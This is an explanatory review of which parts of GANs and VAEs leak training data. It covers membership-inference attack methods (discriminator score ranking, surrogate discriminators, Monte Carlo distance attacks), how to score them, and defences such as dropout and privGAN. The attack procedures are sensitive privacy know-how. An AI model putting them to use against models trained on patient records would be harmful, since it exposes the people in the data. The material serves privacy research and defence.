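# Which Parts of GANs and VAEs Leak Training Data

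## The parts of a GAN and a VAE, and how leakage is measured

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are two types of neural network that generate new data resembling their training data. Either can be trained on photographs of faces to generate faces of people who do not exist, or on hospital records to generate plausible patients. Much of the interest in privacy comes from this medical use. A hospital that is not allowed to share its records can train a model on them and share synthetic records, or the model itself. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* that public health bodies in the United States, Britain and France have already released some form of synthetic patient data.

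The recipient may still learn something about the real patients. How much depends on which part of the model they receive, because a GAN and a VAE each contain two networks, which are exposed to the real records in different ways.

### Training a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, here just a vector of random numbers, and turns it into a synthetic record $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a record $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the record came from the real data and not from the generator. The objective is

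$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real records, $p_z$ is the prior (the fixed distribution, usually Gaussian, that supplies the random numbers), and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws. The left-hand term grows when $D$ scores real records high, the right-hand term when it scores generated ones low. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it.

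In practice, the training program alternates between discriminator and generator steps. In a discriminator step, it draws a batch of latent codes and a batch of real records, runs the generated and real records through $D$, and moves $D$'s weights up the gradient. In a generator step, it draws a new batch of latent codes but no real records, runs the generator's outputs through $D$, and moves $G$'s weights in the direction that makes $D$ score those outputs higher.

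A training record, such as one patient's scan, enters the discriminator steps with the label "real", and each time the weights of $D$ shift a little towards scoring it higher. This happens in every epoch, or full pass through the training set. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) trained GANs for as many as 400 epochs in *LOGAN*, the first study of membership attacks on generative models. The scan never enters a generator step. It affects the generator only through gradients that pass through the discriminator's weights, which the scan helped to set.

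Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this indirect route may be a statistical advantage, since it stops parts of the input from being copied directly into the generator's parameters. It does not limit how much information about the training data reaches the generator, however. If $D$ learns to score the neighbourhood of one scan unusually high, its gradient pushes the generator towards that neighbourhood.

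In theory, with unlimited data, $D$ should never do this. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated records. Its score depends only on how common records like $x$ are in the real and generated distributions, so a training record and an equally typical record from outside the training set would get the same score. Once the generator is perfect, every record scores ½. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that optimising $D$ to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, and a discriminator starts to leak training data when it overfits.

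### Training a VAE

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, put their two networks in a line. The encoder takes a real record $x$ and returns a distribution over latent codes: for each entry of the code, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The training program draws one code $z$ from that distribution, and the decoder turns $z$ back into a record, ideally one close to $x$. For each record, training raises

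$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder's weights, and $q_\phi(z|x)$ is the distribution the encoder returns for $x$. Similarly, $\theta$ is the decoder's weights, and $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the probability the decoder gives to $x$ given $z$. The prior $p(z)$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every entry. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to $x$.

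The expectation is higher when the decoder copies $x$ more faithfully, and its negative is the reconstruction error. The divergence is zero only if the encoder returns mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, but then the code contains nothing about the record and the decoder cannot reproduce it. Training therefore settles on codes that keep information about a record only where it improves reconstruction by more than it increases the divergence.

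Each update uses a batch of real records (100 in the original experiments). The program computes a code for each record as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and then updates the encoder and decoder together. If the same scan is in the batch, the encoder takes it as input. The decoder receives only the code, but the program compares the decoder's output with the scan itself, with no third network in between, and adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the difference.

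Every training record contributes its own reconstruction term to a VAE's objective, so neglecting any record increases the loss. A GAN has no such term, and as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAN-Leaks*, GANs often fail to produce anything resembling some of their training samples. The survey by Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, cites three attack papers that found VAEs easier to attack than GANs and attributed this to heavier overfitting. This is consistent with the VAE's shorter route from record to decoder, though a comparison between particular models of that period can't show that the route is the cause.

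### Two things called a latent code

A GAN's latent codes are random noise, drawn without reference to any patient, so someone who stole every code a GAN had used would have only a list of random numbers. A VAE also starts from noise when it generates new records. The program draws $z$ from the prior and the decoder turns it into a record, without using the encoder.

When a VAE's encoder processes a real record, the resulting $z$ is a summary of that record, and anyone who also has the decoder can turn it back into an approximate copy. A leaked file of these codes is like a leaked file of compressed patient records. A claim that "the latent code leaks" (or doesn't) means little unless we know whether the code came from a real record or was drawn at random.

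### What the attacker holds

Chen and colleagues sorted attacks on GANs into four levels according to which parts the attacker can access. The same levels apply to VAEs, with the decoder in place of the generator.

| Access | What the attacker has | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Generated records, without their latent codes | The owner publishes a synthetic dataset |
| Latent input | Free choice of latent codes, and the record that each produces | The owner runs a service, such as face editing, and keeps the model |
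| White-box generator | The weights of the generator or decoder | The owner publishes the trained generator |
| Full model | The discriminator or encoder as well | The owner publishes everything, or loses it |

Researchers commonly release the generator so that others can check their results and make new samples. Releasing it is also the usual plan when it comes with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence training. Developers normally discard the discriminator after training because it is no longer needed. According to Chen and colleagues, it becomes available when developers publish the whole GAN with its source code so that others can continue training. Hayes and colleagues add that developers may also expose it less voluntarily, through a data breach or by shipping the model inside a mobile app.

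Whether a VAE's encoder is kept after training depends on what the model is used for. Generating samples doesn't require it, but Kingma and Welling already listed coding and representing data among the uses of their method, which require the encoder.

The older papers name these levels inconsistently. Hayes and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the discriminator, while Chen and colleagues use it to mean access to the generator's weights without the discriminator, so their white-box results answer different questions.

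### Membership inference and overfitting

Most of this literature studies membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The attacker, who has access to the model, has to tell which it is. Nearly every attack computes a score for the record and labels it a member if the score passes a threshold.

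The standard example of harm is a model trained on patients with one disease, where learning that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues object that the usual experiment doesn't match this example. If the members and non-members in the test all have HIV, the attacker already knows the diagnosis and can learn only something about the sample, such as who took part in a drug trial.

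Attacks usually work because the model has overfitted. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines overfitting as the model's average loss on fresh records minus its average loss on training records, where the loss measures how wrong the model is. When this gap is large, a simple threshold on the loss can identify some of the training records. The paper proves that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, because a tampered training algorithm can produce a model that generalises well and still reveals which records it was trained on.

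Some leakage remains even without tampering. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that generalise well and found that the records still exposed were mostly outliers, far from the centre of their class. This matters for medical data, where an unusual case may be the one somebody would recognise.

Generators are harder to attack than classifiers. An attacker can feed any record to a classifier and read its confidence, which tends to be higher for members of the training set. A generator accepts only latent codes, so the attacker needs another signal, and the available signals depend on which part of the model the attacker can access.

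Besides inferring membership, an attacker may try to recover copies of the training records (data extraction). Pilgram and colleagues separate identity disclosure, attaching the right name to a record, from attribute disclosure, inferring something sensitive about a person. Property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole. For example, Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that revealed whether the machines that produced the logs had a particular security patch. Papers also use these terms inconsistently. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) uses "attribute inference" to include facts about the make-up of the training data, which Hu and colleagues would call property inference.

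### Scoring an attack

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 records, 100 are members and 900 are not. An attack scores each record, and the attacker sorts the pool by score. The first 24 places hold 15 members and 9 non-members, and the first 100 places hold 40 members and 60 non-members. The other 60 members are spread evenly through the rest of the list.

Hayes and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the size $n$ of the training set and labels the top $n$ records as members. Their "accuracy" is the share of those $n$ records that are true members. Here $n$ is 100 and the accuracy is 40%. The baseline is 10%, since 100 records picked at random would include about 10 members.

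The true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of members the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Here, when the attack has wrongly flagged 9 of the 900 non-members, it has identified 15 of the 100 members, so its TPR is 15%. Random guessing would have a TPR of 1%.

The area under the curve that plots one rate against the other (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. The pool contains 90,000 such pairs, and this attack ranks about 60,300 of them correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

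On a pool with 500 members and 500 non-members, the same attack separates the two groups exactly as well as before, but its top-$n$ accuracy is much higher.

| Measure | Guessing, 10% members | Attack, 10% members | Guessing, 50% members | Attack, 50% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$n$ accuracy | 10% | 40% | 50% | 61% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1% | 15% | 1% | 15% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

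An accuracy figure can't be interpreted without its baseline, the accuracy of random guessing. Hayes and colleagues report 40% accuracy against one GAN trained on a tenth of a collection of 13,233 face photographs. The attack found roughly 530 of the 1,323 training images, while random guessing would have found about 132. They also describe a 19% result as only 9% better than guessing, but the difference is nine percentage points, and 19% is nearly double the 10% baseline. Chen and colleagues report AUC values, for which random guessing scores 0.5, so an AUC of 0.40 would be worse than chance. There is no fixed conversion between accuracy and AUC, since many rankings with different AUCs can put 40 members in the top 100.

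AUC can hide serious leakage. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Its AUC barely exceeds 0.5, even though it fully exposes the membership of those few people. A high AUC can also hide an attack's weakness. In the experiments of *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on an image classifier both reach an AUC of about 0.81, but one of them fails when false accusations have to be rare. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and evaluators have largely followed. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses a false-positive limit of 0.1%. The papers that introduced attacks on GANs and VAEs predate this advice and mostly report AUC or accuracy.

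Even a good rate at 1% can mean little in the field. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, ask what share of the accusations would be correct. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates are members, the answer is

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Jebreel and colleagues set $p$ at 10% and require 95% of accusations to be correct. The attack in the example reaches 62.5% (15 correct out of 24). No attack could pass their test at a 1% false-positive rate, because even catching every member would leave only 92% of accusations correct. At 0.1%, catching 17% of members would be enough. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, whereas Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people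 in a sensitive dataset. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed only attacks on classifiers, so their conclusion doesn't settle the matter for generators, but the arithmetic applies to any attack.

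## The discriminator: ranking records by its score

A GAN's discriminator takes a record as input and returns a single number, which an attacker who holds the discriminator can use to test for membership. In the white-box attack that Hayes and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker runs every record in the pool through a copy of the discriminator, sorts the records by score, and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the known size of the training set. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or collect reference data, and the computation is one pass through the network per record.

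Some later papers, including *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025), rank records by the discriminator's logit, the raw number before a sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The order is the same, but records whose scores would both round to 1 can still be told apart.

### Why training records score high

A discriminator trained on photographs of faces can raise the scores of real images by learning features of faces in general or features specific to one photograph, and the objective rewards both equally. Early in training, general features are enough because the generator's output looks nothing like a face. Once the generator produces realistic faces, those features no longer separate real images from generated ones. The discriminator can still lower its loss by recognising particular training photographs,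 which recur in every epoch.

*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the first epochs, the discriminator scored all real digits high, whether or not they were in the training set, and scored generated digits low. At epoch 100, training, held-out and generated digits scored about the same, so an attacker would have gained little by ranking them. After several hundred epochs, the training digits scored high again, while held-out digits scored as low as generated ones. The generated digits looked realistic at that stage, so a developer judging the model by its samples would not have noticed the problem.

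### Results on faces, objects and retinas

Hayes and colleagues attacked three kinds of GAN. DCGAN was a standard convolutional image model of the time. DCGAN+VAE uses one network as both the GAN's generator and a VAE's decoder. BEGAN has an unusual discriminator, described below. They trained each on a random tenth of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of face photographs, and on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. A further training set contained every LFW photograph of the ten people who appear most often, 12.2% of the collection. The figures are top-$n$ accuracies.

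| Training set | Guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN+VAE | BEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ten people | 12% | 80% at 100 epochs, 98% at 400 | 80% at 100 epochs, 97% at 400 | 60% at 400 epochs |
| LFW, random tenth | 10% | 100% at 250 epochs | 100% at 250 epochs | 62% at 400 epochs |
| CIFAR-10, random tenth | 10% | 100% at 400 epochs | 10–20% until about 250 epochs, 80% at 400 | 19% at the end of training |

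Training for 400 epochs was not excessive. After adjusting for training set size, Hayes and colleagues calculated that the original DCGAN paper used twice as many updates as they did, and the original BEGAN paper 1.5 times as many. A larger training set did not protect DCGAN, since the attack stayed close to 100% at every size they tried.

They also trained a DCGAN on 88,702 retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The attack reached 95%, against 20% for guessing. However, the training set consisted of the images with moderate or worse disease, so the non-members were the healthy and mildly affected eyes. A discriminator could rank the two groups correctly by responding to disease, without memorising any images. The ten-person set has the same weakness, because the non-members are photographs of other people and a discriminator that had only learned the ten faces would do well.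 The random subsets are a cleaner test, and there the attack on DCGAN's discriminator still identified the whole training set.

### Why BEGAN may leak less

Berthelot, Schumm and Metz (2017), in *BEGAN*, used an autoencoder as the discriminator. It compresses an image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from it. For an image $v$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = |v - D(v)|^\eta$$

where $D(v)$ is the rebuilt image and $\eta$ is 1 or 2. The loss is low when the copy is good. Discriminator training lowers $\mathcal{L}(x) - k_t\,\mathcal{L}(G(z))$, which means rebuilding real images well and generated images badly, while generator training lowers $\mathcal{L}(G(z))$. The weight $k_t$ starts at 0, stays between 0 and 1, and changes after every step:

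$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \lambda_k\big(\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(G(z))\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a target ratio between the two losses and $\lambda_k$ is a small learning rate, 0.001 in the original experiments. If the discriminator becomes too strong for the generator, it reconstructs generated images poorly, $\mathcal{L}(G(z))$ rises above $\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x)$, and $k_t$ falls, which reduces the pressure on the discriminator to separate real from generated images. An ordinary GAN has no such adjustment, and the pressure is strongest late in training, when only details specific to the training images are left to separate the two.

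The autoencoder's task probably matters too. Rebuilding a whole image through a narrow code (64 numbers in most of Berthelot and colleagues' experiments) depends mainly on structure that many images share, and memorising one photograph improves the average loss only slightly. An autoencoder can still overfit and rebuild its training images better than others. BEGAN leaked much more from 1,323 faces than from 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because a small set is easier to memorise, although the two collections also differ in other ways. Hayes and colleagues credit BEGAN's better regularisation in general terms. They didn't test the brake and the autoencoder separately, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

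### Memorisation in larger GANs

Researchers who were not studying privacy have found the same overfitting, because it spoils the generated images. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN, which they trained on the more than one million photographs of ImageNet. Whichever regularisation the researchers used, its discriminators classified more than 98% of training images as real, but only 50% to 55% of held-out images. The researchers concluded that the discriminator was memorising the training set. They did not consider this a fault, since its job is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise.

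Treating every record the discriminator classifies as real as a member would be a crude membership test. It would flag 98% of members but also about half of non-members. In a pool with 10% members, only about one in six flagged records would be a member. Ranking records by the score itself might work much better, but Brock and colleagues reported only the classifications.

*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) reports that BigGAN's discriminator overfits CIFAR-10 even when trained on the full dataset, not only on a subset as small as LOGAN's 6,000 images. The gap between its training and held-out accuracy kept growing throughout training, despite spectral normalisation, a widely used method of limiting how sharply a network's output can change.

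Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2, a leading face generator, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. Each run began well, but then the images got worse, and the fewer training images there were, the sooner this happened. They measured overfitting as

$$r_v = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{member}} - \bar{s}_{\text{held-out}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{member}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fake}}}$$

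where the three $\bar{s}$ terms are the discriminator's average logits on training, held-out and generated images. At 0, held-out images score like training images. At 1, they score like fakes. The numerator is the average difference between members and non-members, which is what LOGAN's attack relies on.

To fix this, they applied random flips, rotations, colour shifts and similar changes to every image before the discriminator received it, and made these changes more frequent whenever a related measure showed overfitting. This removed the overfitting at every training set size they tried. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats that finding, but *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) found that a StyleGAN2 discriminator trained on 1,000 faces with augmentation still did poorly on held-out faces. Building the discriminator on features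 from pretrained networks reduced the problem considerably. Less overfitting should mean less leakage, but these papers measured only image quality and overfitting and ran no membership attacks.

### The most that a score can reveal

We can't tell from an average gap how many records an attacker can identify, because two groups of scores can differ on average and still overlap heavily. Shateri and colleagues therefore measure overfitting by the overlap of the scores. In *privGAN*, Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2021) worked out the most any attacker could achieve from the score alone.

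Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each correct guess and loses 1 for each wrong one. Let $f$ be the fraction of members in the pool, $p_i$ the share of members whose score is $d_i$, and $q_i$ the share of non-members with that score. A record drawn at random is a member with score $d_i$ with probability $p_i f$, and a non-member with score $d_i$ with probability $q_i(1-f)$. The best anyone can do at that score is to guess whichever is more likely, which gains the difference between the two on average. Adding up over all scores gives the maximum:

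$$\max_A \mathbb{E}[\Delta_A] = \sum_i \big|p_i f - q_i(1-f)\big|$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members ($f = ½$), this becomes $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, the total variation distance (TVD) between the two sets of scores. The TVD is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The best possible accuracy on a balanced pool is $(1 + \text{TVD})/2$.

A made-up discriminator with three levels of score shows how this works.

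| Score | Share of members | Share of non-members | Best guess, balanced pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | Non-member |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | Non-member |
| High | 60% | 10% | Member |

The differences are 40, 10 and 50 points, so the TVD is half their sum, 0.5, and the best attacker is right 75% of the time. If only 10% of the pool are members, non-member is the better guess at every level. In a pool of 1,000, for example, the high level would contain 90 non-members and 60 members. The formula then gives 0.8, which the attacker could obtain by calling everyone a non-member without looking at the scores. The balanced version is therefore more useful for comparing discriminators.

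Mukherjee and colleagues estimated the TVD by sorting the scores of known members and known non-members into equal bins. A real attacker doesn't know which records are members, so they treat the estimate as a limit on what an attack could achieve. For ordinary GANs trained for 500 epochs on a tenth of each dataset, the TVD ranged from 0.44 on MNIST to 0.91 on CIFAR-10, so the best attacker on a balanced pool would be right between 72% and 96% of the time. On the same models, LOGAN's attack had a top-$n$ accuracy of 47% on MNIST and 72% on both LFW and CIFAR-10. The discriminator therefore doesn't always reveal every member, as it did when Hayes and colleagues obtained 100% with DCGAN on LFW and CIFAR-10.

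The limit applies only to attackers who use the final score. Someone with the discriminator's weights could also examine its inner layers or the gradient that a record produces, and the theorem does not cover how much those would add.

### A failed attack on generated music

Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, tried LOGAN's attack on MuseGAN, a GAN that composes pieces for five instruments as piano rolls (grids showing which notes sound when). They trained the default model on half of a collection of 21,425 piano rolls for 20,000 rounds. To provoke overfitting, they trained another model on only a tenth of the collection for 200,000 rounds.

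The attack identified on average 50.4% of the default model's members and 11% of the other's. Random guessing would have done about as well, because members made up 49.7% of the first pool (12,992 of 26,154 samples) and 10.1% of the second (2,639 of 26,154). Chow and colleagues describe the second result as even worse than the first, but if anything it was slightly further above guessing, and at its best, after 80,000 rounds, the second attack found 13.4% of members. They also report an overall accuracy of about 82% on the second model, which they take as a sign that the discriminator was overly cautious. Random guessing would score about the same, because most of the pool are non-members and so most guesses of "non-member" are right.

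They suggest that limits on computing power or the design of MuseGAN may have kept the models from overfitting much, or that symbolic music may be so repetitive that one piece looks much like another. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The second model was meant to overfit, but its discriminator gave members and non-members nearly the same scores, so it hadn't overfit in the way this attack exploits. It is still unknown whether a music discriminator that did memorise its training set would leak like DCGAN's.

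### Defences and what they cost

Hayes and colleagues tested two common regularisation methods on LFW. They applied weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, to every layer of both networks. They applied dropout, which switches off random connections during training, to every layer of the discriminator with probability 0.5. They trained on photographs of the ten most photographed people and, separately, of the 500 most photographed. The figures are percentage points above random guessing. The 500-person column starts lower partly because random guessing is more accurate when members make up more of the pool.

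| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 52 |
| Weight normalisation | 88 | 46 |
| Dropout | 70 | 23 |

Weight normalisation barely helped and often made training unstable. Dropout more than halved the attacker's advantage in the larger set, but the GAN needed more epochs to produce plausible images. Hayes and colleagues had found that the attack works better as the images improve, so some of dropout's benefit may come from the model having learned less by the time of the attack. They also tried differentially private training, but it had to add enough noise to ruin the images before the attack did no better than guessing.

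The same trade-off appeared in attempts to stabilise BigGAN's training. Penalising the discriminator's gradients at the recommended strength prevented sudden collapses but cut the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, by 45%. Dropout and other penalties had similar effects, and none of them stopped the memorisation.

privGAN, the defence that Mukherjee and colleagues proposed, changes the GAN's structure. It splits the training data at random into $N$ parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. An additional network, the privacy discriminator, learns to tell which generator made a given image, and each generator's loss includes a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for being identifiable. A generator that copied peculiarities of its own part would be easy to identify, so the penalty pushes all of them towards what the parts have in common. To attack a privGAN,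 Mukherjee and colleagues took each record's highest score from any of the discriminators. The table gives top-$n$ accuracy, for which guessing scores 10%, followed by the TVD.

| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | privGAN, λ = 0.1 | privGAN, λ = 1 | privGAN, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47%, 0.44 | 14%, 0.31 | 12%, 0.24 | 10%, 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.32 | 19%, 0.28 | 10%, 0.16 |
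| LFW | 72%, 0.76 | 15%, 0.24 | 11%, 0.10 | 9%, 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72%, 0.91 | 57%, 0.37 | 42%, 0.37 | 15%, 0.24 |

On LFW, the TVD rises again at $\lambda = 10$, although the attack does no better than guessing. The TVD measures any difference between the two sets of scores, even when members score lower, and it includes chance differences when few records fall into a bin.

To measure quality, Mukherjee and colleagues trained image classifiers on the synthetic images and tested them on real ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, the classifiers lost almost no accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Higher values reduced accuracy more and made some classes overrepresented at the expense of others. Leakage was still considerable at $\lambda = 1$ on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset.

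Their theory explains the generators better than the discriminators. The penalty doesn't appear in the discriminators' objective, which still rewards each one for giving high scores to its part of the data, so the evidence that discriminators leak less comes from the table, not the theorem. Shateri and colleagues add that splitting the data works poorly for small datasets and that training several GANs takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, MEGAN, trains one GAN on all the data with a modified loss. They report that it reduces the success of discriminator attacks to about the level of guessing, with a small loss of quality.

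### Who would have a discriminator

All of these attacks require the discriminator, which developers seldom release. Brock and colleagues, for example, released only BigGAN's generators. An attacker might get a discriminator through a leak, but some developers also publish both networks so that others can continue the training. HiFi-GAN turns a compact representation of speech into audio. A copy of its documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers a universal model "with discriminator weights" as a starting point for other datasets. The published file for the image generator R3GAN, also on Hugging Face, lists discriminator components beside the generator.

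Discriminators may also be kept for use after training. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) uses one to correct a network that outlines objects in images, adjusting the network on each new image until the discriminator scores the outline as realistic. Some of its discriminators ended up giving the same output for real and fake examples, so an attacker could not use their scores to rank records. Others memorised the real training examples and classified unseen real ones as fake. Anyone planning to release a discriminator could first check for memorisation with a held-out set.

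Mukherjee and colleagues recommend sharing only synthetic data where possible. If the model has to be public, for instance so that others can reproduce the research, they advise withholding the privacy discriminator and perhaps releasing only some of the generator–discriminator pairs.

A developer can also run the attack on their own model, even if they never release the discriminator. Hayes and colleagues suggest stopping training when the images are good but the attack still does badly. For DCGAN+VAE on CIFAR-10, that would have meant stopping by about epoch 250. A low score at the end of training doesn't prove that the generator is safe, because the generator learned from every version of the discriminator and the developer tests only the last one. The generator may also leak less than a high score suggests. When a DCGAN was trained on a random tenth of LFW, the attack on its discriminator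 identified all of the training members, but an attacker with only generated samples identified 40% of them.

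## Generated samples alone: surrogate networks and nearby samples

The owner of a model can keep both networks and all latent codes private and publish only synthetic records, which is the usual plan for synthetic patient data. This gives an attacker little information, because the published records don't include scores for real ones. But an overfitted generator produces too many records close to its training data, and attacks that use only generated samples look for that excess.

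Generated samples alone probably give an attacker weaker evidence about a training record than the discriminator would, because in a GAN the record influences the samples only through the generator, and the attacker has only a limited number of samples.

### A surrogate discriminator

Hayes and colleagues trained a replacement for the missing discriminator. The attacker trains a surrogate GAN, using samples from the victim model as the real data. The surrogate discriminator learns to score the victim's output high and the surrogate generator's output low. The attacker then ranks the candidate records by this score, as with a stolen discriminator. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, and can also target models that have no discriminator, such as VAEs.

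The surrogate discriminator has processed no real records before the attack, so it can give members higher scores than non-members only if the victim's samples cluster near the members. Hayes and colleagues used a DCGAN as the surrogate and attacked DCGAN and DCGAN+VAE models that they had trained for 400 epochs. The figures are top-$n$ accuracies.

| Training set | Guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN+VAE |
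|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ten people | 12% | 63% | 63% |
| LFW, random tenth | 10% | 40% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, random tenth | 10% | 37% | 20% |

On the random subsets, the surrogate found up to four times as many members as guessing would, but far fewer than the real discriminator, which identified every member for DCGAN. The 63% result is open to the same doubt as the discriminator results for the ten-person set. On the retina photographs, the attack reached 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

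Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap on CIFAR-10 to architecture, since the surrogate matched the DCGAN victim but not the DCGAN+VAE. However, the mismatch made almost no difference on faces. The DCGAN+VAE had also overfitted less on CIFAR-10, where an attack using its own discriminator identified 80% of members, compared with 100% for the DCGAN. This could explain much of the gap.

The attack takes little computing time but many samples. Hayes and colleagues needed about 42 minutes on one graphics card and 1.6 million samples, while the victim models trained on random subsets had at most 6,000 training images. An attacker could draw that many samples from an online service that generates images on request, but a downloaded synthetic dataset usually has a fixed number of records, often about as many as the original.

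*An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* describes a related attack that also trains a network on the victim's samples (12,800 of them). The attack learns an encoder that maps each sample back to a latent code, and it uses the victim's own generator, with the weights frozen, as the decoder. The attacker therefore needs the generator's weights as well as the samples.

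### Attackers who already know some of the data

Some attackers may already know part of the training set, for example from an earlier leak or from photographs posted online. Hayes and colleagues used such knowledge by adding known members to the surrogate's "real" examples and known non-members to its "fake" ones. They waited 1,000 training steps before adding them because starting sooner produced a weaker discriminator. The target model was a DCGAN trained on a random tenth of each collection.

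| What the attacker knows | LFW | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 37% |
| 20% of members | Nearly 60% | No gain |
| 30% of members and 30% of non-members | 60% | 58% |

The attacker in the bottom row already had 30 of every 100 members, which could explain most of the large improvement. If those members stayed in the pool and the attack found them all, the 60% on LFW means that it found 30 of the other 70, or 43%. The same calculation gives 40% on CIFAR-10. Both are close to what the attack achieved with no knowledge. Hayes and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the members the attacker didn't know.

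On the retina photographs, knowing 30% of each group raised accuracy from 22% to 81%, too large an increase to explain this way. But the members were the more diseased eyes, so a surrogate with labelled examples of both groups could have learned to recognise the disease rather than membership.

They also tried a simpler attack for someone who knows only non-members. The attacker trains a single classifier to separate 20% of the non-members from the victim's samples and uses its score to rank the remaining data. This did no better than guessing, though later work showed that data from outside the training set can help an attacker a great deal.

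### Why average distance fails

Another approach skips the surrogate and measures distances between real and generated images. Hayes and colleagues computed the average Euclidean distance from each real image to the images a DCGAN had generated, and predicted that those with the smallest averages were members. This did no better than random guessing on either LFW or CIFAR-10.

Some algebra shows why. For generated samples $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with average $\bar{g}$, the average squared distance to a record $x$ is

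$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|x - g_i\|^2 = \|x - \bar{g}\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|g_i - \bar{g}\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$, so this method ranks records only by how close they are to the average generated image. A blurry, typical face ranks high whether or not it was in the training set. Even an exact copy of $x$ among a million samples would change the average for $x$ by only about one part in a million. Hayes and colleagues used plain distances, for which the equation holds only roughly.

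Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, therefore ignored every sample that was not very close to the record. Their Monte Carlo attack scores a record by the share of samples that fall within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\text{number of samples } g \text{ with } d(g, x) \le \varepsilon}{n}$$

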